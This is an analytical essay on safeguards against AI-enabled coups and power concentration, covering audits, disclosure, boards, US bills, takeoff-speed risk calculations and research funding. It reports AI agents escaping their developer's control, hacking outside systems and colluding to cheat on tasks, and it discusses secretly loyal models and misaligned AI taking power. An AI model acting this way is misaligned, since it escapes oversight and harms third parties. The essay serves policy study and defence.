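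People already disagree about who should do this kind of work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to the effective altruism movement, which has funded and staffed much AI safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning their own standards body, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). A body run by the companies or an agency run by the president would be a poor sole inspector, because each would answer to someone the rule is meant to restrain. An inspector who reported to the legislature and published the results would be a better choice.

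The proposal conflicts most clearly with withholding dangerous systems. In April, Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview while the company kept it from the public. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to sell it to everyone or stop using it. Stopping might sometimes be good, because a company that couldn't make a model safe enough to sell couldn't use it to build a more powerful one. But it would also have prevented Anthropic from helping others repair their software first.

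Lawmakers could exempt dangerous models as long as vetted organisations could buy them. But somebody would have to choose the organisations, and the most powerful models, which are the reason for the rule, would be the most likely to be exempt. A better version might require companies to sell every model they use for real work, but let them block help with narrow subjects such as hacking and biology. Anthropic does roughly this with its current models, so the rule would change little for Anthropic now. The rule would matter if a company stopped selling its best systems once they could do its research.

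### Level competition and time for safety work

Keeping several developers equally capable would also stop one of them from dominating. Cotra points out that this would be hard to engineer and would make an AI takeover more likely, because developers in a closer race have less time to work on alignment. For example, a company with a two-week lead can't spend two months on safety and still be first.

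Cotra's own rule has the same drawback, although she presents it as an alternative to keeping companies level. Competitors could buy access to the leader's AI researchers and use them to catch up. This would help them less if the leader had far more chips, but then the rule would also do less to prevent a coup.

The argument for giving the leading company more time depends on the company using it for safety work. But an executive could use the same months to build a secretly loyal model. A long lead is much less worrying if outsiders can see what the company is doing with it. This is a reason to settle how outsiders will inspect the company before debating how close the race should be.

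Governments could also make time for safety work by slowing every developer at once, so that none would need a lead over its rivals to be careful. One of the bills now before the US Congress would allow this, but it wouldn't bind developers in China, and the extra time would last only until a rival that kept going caught up. A reader of Cotra's essay proposed going further by preventing AI from matching human researchers.

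### Disclosure of capabilities and compute

People can object to a misuse of AI only if they know about it. Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose what their internal models can do, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much compute. Developers should also describe their safeguards against coups and publish estimates of the risk, with redactions where necessary. Information too sensitive to publish should still go to a significant number of employees, officials in the executive, legislators from every major party, and expert bodies. Auditors would check that the information was accurate and the redactions justified.

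Records of compute use may be especially valuable because they can show what someone is doing with a model, while test scores only show what it could do. If a company's declared projects account for only 80% of its chips' capacity, an inspector can ask about the other 20%. A plotter could disguise a secret project as ordinary research, but would then have to deceive the people who know what that research needs.

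Recent accidents suggest that outsiders shouldn't rely on companies to report on themselves. Görgen describes how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without OpenAI noticing. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered the intrusions. OpenAI learned in August that another agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Nobody has suggested that these incidents were part of a plot. But a company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed its agents doing, and an executive with something to hide would presumably be less forthcoming than OpenAI was.

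In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked Senate leaders to require independent audits, and said that models need more examination before companies deploy them, both internally and externally. In October the group proposed that companies also disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such disclosures could show how close a company was to automating its research, at which point a short lead could start to grow quickly.

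### Boards and legislatures

Davidson and colleagues recommend strong, independent company boards, and company AI that refuses to help executives undermine the board's oversight. A board may not be able to make a chief executive's dismissal last. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

That episode shows how much power employees can have while a company depends on them. That power helped a chief executive then, but staff could also use it against one. Davidson and colleagues therefore want employees to keep some influence over AI development even after AI could replace them. A board overseeing an automated company would need its own technical staff, its own access to the models and some control over the passwords. Otherwise, a dismissed executive might still control the systems.

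Authority can also be divided between companies. If separate firms design the chips, train the models, adapt them for customers and sell access, each has some power to refuse. Davidson and colleagues would discourage AI companies from designing their own chips for this reason. They are more hopeful about contracts between developers and governments that let either side veto especially dangerous projects, since contracts are relatively easy to arrange.

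Legislators should demand information rather than wait for it. In the United States, Congress can issue subpoenas and make oversight a condition of government funding. Opposition members need access as well, because the president's party may control the committees. They also need staff who can understand the information.

### Protecting whistleblowers

If official disclosure fails, an employee may be the only person who can warn outsiders. Davidson and colleagues want secure reporting channels and protection against retaliation. They also suggest that AI systems could alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts might replace some of the warnings lost as companies automate, but OpenAI has told its models not to act as whistleblowers, and false alarms could be harmful. Sending alerts only to a court or a legislative committee would limit the damage from a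 mistake.

Warnings that stay inside a company can easily fail. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees told management the company wasn't adequately monitoring new models during testing. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. A secure channel to a regulator might have reached someone who could insist on better monitoring.

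Protection against retaliation is harder to design, because retaliation can look like ordinary discipline. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher for giving confidential information to an outside evaluator, and the researcher says that talking to evaluators was part of the job. The company needs to protect secrets, including information that could help someone steal a model. But if it alone decides which conversations break its rules, other employees may stop talking to evaluators, even if this dismissal was justified.

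A law that protected only reports to government agencies wouldn't cover the researcher in this example. Lawmakers could approve outside evaluators to whom employees may disclose safety information, set rules for handling secrets, and let an independent body review dismissals quickly. Quick review matters most in a fast takeoff, when a court might rule in favor of an employee only after the company had trained several more generations of models.

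### Safeguards for a single national project

A government that merged the leading developers would remove many of these checks at once. Cotra proposed her rule with private companies in mind, and one reader replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project might have more time for safety and better protection against theft, but they still advise against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

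If a government goes ahead anyway, they recommend centralising as little as possible. It could partner with private companies instead of nationalising them. The project might train the models and license several companies to adapt them and sell access. Customers could then choose between suppliers, but a secret loyalty in the original model could carry over into every supplier's version. Licensing therefore does more to prevent exclusive access than to prevent secret loyalties.

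Legislative committees and courts should oversee the project, ideally with allied governments. The wartime Quebec Agreement between the United States and Britain is a partial precedent. It set up a joint committee, with a Canadian representative, to manage the development of nuclear weapons. The project would also need formal rules requiring its AI to follow the law and not to serve any person's or party's political interests.

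Appointing or removing the project's leaders could require the legislature's approval, and the most important decisions could require several of those leaders to agree. The legislature's control over removal is probably more valuable than its control over appointment, because a president who can dismiss anyone at will can keep replacing officials until one complies, as Nixon did in 1973.

### What exists in December 2026

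The main new measure in the United States is a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

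The companies have since agreed that by 31 December each will form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

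In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the agreement a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose sanctions. Görgen's objection is more important for preventing coups, because a chief executive who dominated the board could keep a bad audit secret. The announced controls also concern models that misbehave or hack other systems, and don't obviously cover executives who misuse a model that works as intended. Outside auditors could still be useful if their job later grew to include secret loyalties and executive access.

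Three bills in Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. The table also includes the main state and European laws, covered earlier.

| Measure | Status | Would it bind a chief executive? | Would it bind a head of state? |
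|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Signed, voluntary | Only through the board and public pressure | No |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Bill | Partly: outside verification, but no binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Bill | Yes, when the company wants to release a model | No |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Discussion draft | Yes, including before internal use | No |
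| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | They require reports on internal use, but don't limit who may use a model | No, but a president can't repeal them |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enacted | Mostly for models on the European market | No, but a US president can't repeal them |

The original FRONTIER Act, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill has been revised since July and now leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills. This helps divide control, because a president who captured the federal regulator would still face state regulators. California's law therefore matters outside California, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices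 in implementing it to affect AI governance worldwide.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff argued for independent monitors inside AI companies. His MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organisations and would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The approval requirement wouldn't stop an executive who didn't intend to release the model.

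The SAFE AI Act would do the most to restrain such an executive. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A ban would keep human employees in place who might notice a plot, and it would slow the process that turns a short lead into a long one.

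In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. A fine is unlikely to deter someone who expects to control the government that collects it. On-site evaluators would be better protection, as long as they could see everything and report to someone outside the executive branch.

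If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect only 18 months later, in July 2028. On Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, Claude might be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research about half a year before then. The bill has only one Republican sponsor, and Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in both houses.

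None of these measures would directly restrain a head of state, and the federal bills could even help one. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary. A president could use emergency orders to stop a hostile company's model while a friendly company kept operating, much as an export-control order took Anthropic's models offline in June. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring officials to give their reasons to both parties and by letting a court review each order within days. It would also need to limit the government's own use of AI, for example through the rules on purchasing and military command that Davidson and colleagues propose.

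### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

Someone powerful enough to stage a coup may also be able to dismiss the auditors first. Davidson and colleagues admit that a leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but they think the safeguards would still reduce the risk considerably.

One reason is that other people control some of the safeguards. A chief executive can't abolish a legislative committee, and a president can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service. Removing a disclosure rule also takes information away from legislators, employees and other companies, who may fight the change.

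The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports this. The government couldn't simply remove the company's restrictions, and its attempt led to a public fight in two courts. But it could stop using Claude and buy from suppliers with looser terms. A contract can therefore reveal a leader's intentions, but it may not keep the restriction in force unless all the good suppliers insist on similar terms.

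Davidson and colleagues also expect many people to seize power only if an easy opportunity arises. They imagine a leader who isn't considering a coup and asks a superintelligent helpful-only model how to achieve some political goal. The model recommends taking power as the most effective option and supplies a plan that lets the leader deny serious wrongdoing. Without private use of such a model, the leader may never think of a coup. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many potential coup leaders are opportunists, and the argument offers little reassurance about those who aren't.

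The safeguards mainly slow a determined leader down and warn others. Dismissing an auditor, cutting off a committee and switching off the logs are separate acts, and each could alert people who still have some power to respond. The delay and warning are lost if a single emergency declaration can suspend all the safeguards. Legislators who write the safeguards into law should state that emergency powers don't override them, and should make sure the people warned have capable AI of their own.

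## How strong the case for priority is

If most safeguards only slow a determined leader down, the case for building them depends heavily on how likely a coup is and how bad it would be. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk comparable in importance to an AI takeover but much more neglected. They argue that an AI-enabled coup could be catastrophic and hard to reverse, that it is reasonably likely, that few people are trying to prevent it, and that useful work is available, some of which people have to do before the AI exists. A fast takeoff strengthens some of these claims much more than others.

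### How bad and how lasting a coup could be

Davidson and colleagues think an AI-enabled coup might give someone control of the world, which none of the 227 successful coups that Powell and Thyne counted did. They suggest that the best strategy for taking over the world could be to seize the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI, and expand from there. Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so.

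Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* explains why such a regime might last. Dictatorships can end when their leaders die, when foreign powers intervene or when citizens rebel. A sufficiently advanced AI system could hold a detailed version of a ruler's goals and keep pursuing them after the ruler's death. Obedient security forces could put down a rebellion, and a regime that governed the whole world would face no foreign powers. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* makes permanence part of the definition, so a group has extreme power only if its position is structurally entrenched.

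A dictator could get the first two of these protections while ruling only one country, but the third requires that country to dominate all the others. When Gabon's president was overthrown in 1964, foreign troops put him back in office within three days. Reversing a coup in a nuclear power would be harder, but rival states could still limit what its regime did abroad and might outlast it. So the argument that a coup would be permanent is much stronger if the country where it happens is far ahead in AI, which is more likely in a fast takeoff.

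Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes another way a coup could make the future worse. If only a few people shape the future, they will probably bring fewer value systems to it. People with different values can each give way on what matters less to them, a kind of bargain philosophers call *moral trade*. For instance, one group might care mostly about wilderness and another about building cities, and with enough land both could get most of what they want. A dictator who cares about neither has no reason to make the deal. Forethought also sees downsides to moral diversity, and a dictator could in principle have excellent values, but a willingness to seize power illegitimately is some evidence against that.

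A global AI-enabled dictatorship would concentrate power far more than it is concentrated today. Power is already very unequal. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

### Which routes need a fast takeoff

The routes to a coup differ greatly in how much they depend on takeoff speed:

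| Route | What a fast takeoff adds | What remains in a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access | A lead of months becomes worth years of progress | Rivals usually catch up, unless a government merges the developers |
| Secret military build-up | One group could overtake every army in weapons design | Fairly little, because other armies would be developing similar weapons |
| Secret loyalties | AI does the difficult work of inserting them, and outside auditors may have much weaker AI | Insiders and spies could still try, against better-equipped auditors |
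| Obedient AI weapons | Better designs and pressure to skip tests, though factories may lag behind | Much of the risk, since armies have longer to buy the weapons |
| Obedient AI in government | Less time for courts and legislatures to react | Most of the risk |

The last route needs only enough automation to make uncooperative officials replaceable, so it could work even if every developer had equally good AI. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and two refuse to supply AI civil servants that put the president's orders above court rulings. The president can buy them from the third. The opposition could still get excellent legal and political advice from the other two companies' models, but it wouldn't command the tax agency or the police.

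A slow takeoff could even make some of these routes more dangerous. An army couldn't replace much of its hardware in a one-year takeoff, but over fifteen years it could replace most of its soldiers with machines. Legislators would also have fifteen years to write rules for those machines, but to use that time they would have to treat the problem as urgent without a crisis to prompt them.

### How much takeoff speed changes the risk

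A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk of an AI-enabled coup in a leading AI country is 20% if takeoff is fast and 5% if it is slow. Let $p$ be the probability of a fast takeoff. The overall risk is then

$$R = 20\% \times p + 5\% \times (1-p)$$

The risk is 12.5% if a fast takeoff has a 50% chance, and 8% if it has a 20% chance. Someone who became much more sceptical of a fast takeoff would therefore cut their estimate of the risk by about a third, but would still think it was high.

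That conclusion depends on the figure for a slow takeoff, which is the one researchers have discussed less. Here is the same calculation with different values for it, keeping the risk under a fast takeoff at 20%:

| Risk if takeoff is slow | Overall risk, fast takeoff at 50% | Overall risk, fast takeoff at 20% | Reduction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 54% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 8% | 36% |
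| 15% | 17.5% | 16% | 9% |

The debate about takeoff is crucial for people who mainly fear a company with exclusive access, because they should probably choose something like the top row. Those more worried about a president with an obedient civil service should choose a row nearer the bottom, and could largely ignore the debate.

But the value of starting work now depends more on takeoff speed than the risk does. Suppose research begun today would reduce the risk by a tenth. In a fast takeoff, nobody would have time to do this research later, so starting now lowers the 20% risk by 2 percentage points. In a slow takeoff, suppose other people would do three quarters of the research in time anyway. Then starting now lowers the 5% risk by only about 0.13 points. With even odds of a fast takeoff, the expected benefit is about 1.06 points. If the chance of a fast takeoff is one in five instead,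 the expected benefit falls by more than half, to 0.5 points, while the overall risk falls by only about a third.

Work with an early deadline is an exception. For instance, the chance to require law-following AI while agencies can still manage without it will eventually pass in a slow takeoff too.

### An estimate from November 2026

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This is a conditional estimate. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century, whether quickly or slowly, and that people solve alignment.

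To get an unconditional number, one has to multiply by the chance that both assumptions hold. For example, someone who gives superintelligence this century an 80% chance, and thinks alignment would then have a 50% chance of being solved, would get

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 23\% \approx 9\%$$

plus whatever risk there is of a small group taking control when the assumptions fail.

nonplus breaks the danger into separate routes and gives a probability for each. The numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model, which takes more detailed gut estimates as its inputs, and the ranges are wide. Models like this are useful for finding out where people disagree, but they can be very sensitive to small changes. Suppose a route requires someone to attempt it, to get past everyone who could stop them, and then to stay in power, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%. The route has a 6% chance. If someone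 else gives 45%, 60% and 75%, the chance is about 20%. Neither person would seem unreasonable, and there is very little evidence to decide between them. The 23% is best treated as one informed person's judgment, set out clearly enough for others to argue with.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which the leader of an AI company takes control add up to only about 8%.

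The autocracy route doesn't require a coup, because the dictator already controls a state and only has to win the competition between states. The 23% estimate includes this route, so it is too high for the chance that an AI-enabled coup leads to control of the future. But it leaves out coups that ruin one country without deciding the fate of the rest, and these could be considerably more likely.

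The estimate for company leaders is low mainly because their own governments can see a company becoming too powerful and have the means to stop it. The events of June 2026 support the claim that governments have the means, since one export-control order took Anthropic's best models away from all its users within hours. It is less certain that governments would see the danger in time. If a company keeps its strongest system to itself and AI does the research, officials may not see how powerful the company has become until it is too late.

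Cotra describes two ways a company could overpower its government in a fast takeoff. If the armed forces and police depend on AI that the company has trained to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or the company could keep its AI internal and use it to develop weapons that seriously threaten the US military. Both are much less plausible if rivals are close behind, so takeoff speed probably matters more for the 8% than for the rest of the estimate.

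A company leader who couldn't defeat the government might join it instead, which is one reason to take the second of nonplus's main routes seriously. The government would then be protecting the company it was supposed to stop. On this estimate, heads of government account for most of the risk, yet none of the main laws, bills and agreements on frontier AI would directly restrain a head of state.

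### Whether misaligned AI would take power first

Many researchers think that people who used AI to seize power would not keep it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long studied the dangers of superintelligence. MIRI argues that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that if researchers build one with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is that everyone dies, including any dictator who had the system.

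Later events have given this view some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These agents were far from superintelligent, but their developer didn't control them well, which makes it hard to be confident that the next few generations will reliably obey an executive.

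If MIRI is right, the risk of a lasting human dictatorship is small. Lowering the chance that alignment succeeds from 50% to 5% reduces the 9% in the earlier calculation to about 0.9%. Someone who accepts the 5% figure would be mistaken to work on coups ahead of alignment, and arguments that coup research is neglected probably wouldn't change that. The case for ranking coups alongside AI takeover therefore requires at least moderate optimism about alignment.

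The case for priority doesn't need certainty. Someone could stage a coup with AI that was good enough to run a police force but not capable of overthrowing its owner. Work against coups can also make an AI takeover less likely. Cotra mentions a scenario in which misaligned systems running the American and Chinese armed forces cooperate to disempower both governments, even though the systems have different goals. How much of each army the systems already controlled would matter a lot, and rules against concentrated command would help against misaligned systems too.

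*New 80k problem profile*, which introduced the 80,000 Hours article on power concentration, reports two complaints about separating human takeover from AI takeover. The first is that most scenarios would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so the two kinds of takeover would be hard to tell apart at the time. The second is that it hardly matters who ends up in charge, because most of the value of the future is lost either way. These complaints weaken the case for a completely separate research field and strengthen the case for work that protects against both kinds of takeover, such as audits for hidden objectives.

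### Whether people would lose power gradually instead

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without anyone trying to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reasonably well partly because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people, organisations that keep people in important roles lose out to those that don't.

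People might try to use politics to protect their economic position, or culture to protect their politics. Kulveit and colleagues think this could fail because the economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people.

Gradual disempowerment may well be more likely than a coup. It could happen through ordinary competition and steady improvements in AI, without a fast takeoff, exclusive access to AI, or anyone plotting to seize power. But it would also make a coup easier, even when only partly complete, because gradual automation removes the officials and soldiers who could refuse an illegal order.

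Other outcomes fall in between. Hadshar, speaking to 80,000 Hours, imagines a rich, automated America that still holds elections. Voters choose the candidate who offers the most generous benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Nobody has broken the constitution, and many voters are content. Law-following AI would do little to prevent this, since every step could be legal. Stronger legislatures, independent sources of information and a tax system that still depends on ordinary citizens would probably help more.

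The possibility of gradual disempowerment is a good reason not to focus only on preventing coups, but a weaker reason to neglect them, because a coup could happen sooner and leave less time to correct mistakes. If researchers have to choose between measures, those that keep people involved in government look especially valuable because they help against both risks.

### Whether AI will spread too slowly

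A superhuman model doesn't replace police officers until someone buys it, connects it to the police force's systems and lets it make decisions. Governments are often slow to do any of this. If they take decades, they could learn from early mistakes, and a plotter would need human cooperation for most of that time.

This is a strong objection to the routes that involve armies of robots, and a fairly good one to those that involve quickly replacing a whole civil service. It is weaker against a plot inside an AI company, where the technology is already in place and the staff are used to relying on it. A plotter could also automate only part of the state. Someone who wanted to harass the opposition, for example, might need AI in only one tax office and one surveillance unit.

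Governments have been quick to adopt AI for some kinds of repression. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, find that AI is already a crucial tool for authoritarian leaders, giving them scale, speed and efficiency. But they also find that AI helps individuals and activists organise, resist and hold governments to account, and that corruption is now much harder for autocrats to hide.

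AI helps activists too, which is evidence against assuming that it always favours the ruler. But a tool for organising strikes is much less useful once the government can replace the strikers. Slow adoption is therefore most reassuring if it happens in every sector, including the security forces. A state that automated its security forces quickly and everything else slowly would be harder to resist than you would expect from the overall pace of adoption.

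### Whether to slow or ban superintelligence

If the worst coups require superintelligence, governments could try to stop anyone from building it. Bensinger and colleagues think an aggressive enough policy response could avert catastrophe. A ban that worked would prevent any takeover that depended on superintelligence, whether by humans or by AI.

One reply is that a dangerous concentration of power may not require superintelligence. AI that was only as capable as competent officials could replace them, so a ban meant to prevent every AI-enabled coup might have to begin much earlier, perhaps quite soon. In the invented example above, lowering the chance of a fast takeoff from 50% to 20% would reduce the risk from 12.5% to 8%, and ruling one out entirely would still leave a 5% risk.

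On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

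To measure progress towards a limit, they suggested *perplexity*, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That last problem is particularly serious for coups, because a company could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking or long-term planning without making it much better at predicting text.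 The company could then stay within a perplexity limit while the model's coup-enabling capabilities grew.

An agreed pace could still help prevent coups. It would give legislators and auditors more time, and make it less likely that a lead of a few months turned into an overwhelming advantage. The companies could also make protection against coups one of the safeguards required to pass each limit. But outsiders would have to check the companies' internal models. Otherwise, a developer that secretly broke the agreement would gain the lead that the others had given up.

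A ban or a limit on AI also needs somebody to enforce it, and it could increase the risk of a coup if the enforcers are exempt. Suppose a government gains the power to inspect every large data centre and shut down any project it considers too advanced, but exempts its own military research. The head of state could then have the only superhuman AI in the country and the legal authority to stop anyone from building a rival. International inspection, courts that could review each shutdown, and a rule that covered the government's own projects would make this much less likely.

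### Money and people

80,000 Hours counted a few dozen people working on extreme power concentration. By one estimate from within the field, perhaps only about a dozen of them do so full-time. The organisations involved include Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI.

Neglect matters because an extra researcher can usually accomplish more in a field where the most promising projects haven't been started. Suppose AI-enabled coups are half as important as AI takeover and have a tenth as many researchers. If the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the number already in the field, that researcher would accomplish five times as much working on coups as on takeover. This assumes the two problems are equally tractable, and nobody knows whether they are. The headcounts also leave out many people whose work is useful against coups, such as security engineers, election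 lawyers, evaluators at METR and scholars of civil-military relations.

Funders have started to treat the field's small size as an opportunity. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, offered up to $4 million in 2024 for projects to reduce AI-driven power concentration. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, ran a larger call for proposals that closed on 2 July 2026. It expected typical grants to start at $100,000 to $2 million a year and last 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals possible for successful projects. A separate track funded people moving into the field, for example through training or time away from teaching.

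The call had twelve priority areas:

- **Understanding the problem:** foundational research, and monitoring of how companies and governments are using AI.
- **AI systems and their developers:** secret loyalties, company policies and law-following AI.
- **The state:** oversight of AI in government, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.
- **Society:** new economic and political institutions, and AI tools that inform citizens.
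- **Capacity:** more computing power in democracies, and training for people entering the field.

Most of these areas would still be worth working on if takeoff were slow. Oversight of government, surveillance, weapons and economic institutions would all still matter, and might matter more. Building computing power in democracies is the area most relevant to nonplus's autocracy route, though the same computing power would help a democratic leader planning a coup. The list looks like a sensible response to uncertainty about takeoff, even though Longview Philanthropy justifies its urgency partly by the possibility of very rapid progress.

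Longview Philanthropy admits it has no detailed forecasts of how power could become concentrated. It thinks steps that are hard to reverse could plausibly happen within five years, so it asked for projects that would produce something useful in months. This favours work such as drafting purchasing rules or testing audits over long academic studies, and some questions about institutions may not fit that schedule.

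Money on this scale could roughly double a field of a few dozen people quickly. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, ten $1 million grants would pay for 50 people for a year. Finding 50 people with suitable experience might be harder than paying them. Forethought runs a form for people who want to work on power concentration, and refers some of them to other researchers. *New 80k problem profile* says some applicants may get help with funding or mentorship, but doesn't promise everyone a reply.

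Growing the field quickly carries its own risks. Longview Philanthropy asked applicants to explain how others might misuse their results, and warned that some protections against secret loyalties could also help a state control how companies train their models. It excluded partisan proposals and any meant to influence elections. That is probably necessary, because researchers would find it very hard to persuade a party's legislators to restrain the executive if that party saw the field as a campaign against its own leader. But staying out of party politics will be difficult when studying how a sitting head of government might seize power. 80,000 Hours advises that most people shouldn't yet work on the problem directly, which seems easier to defend for amateurs than for lawyers, engineers and former officials who know the institutions involved.
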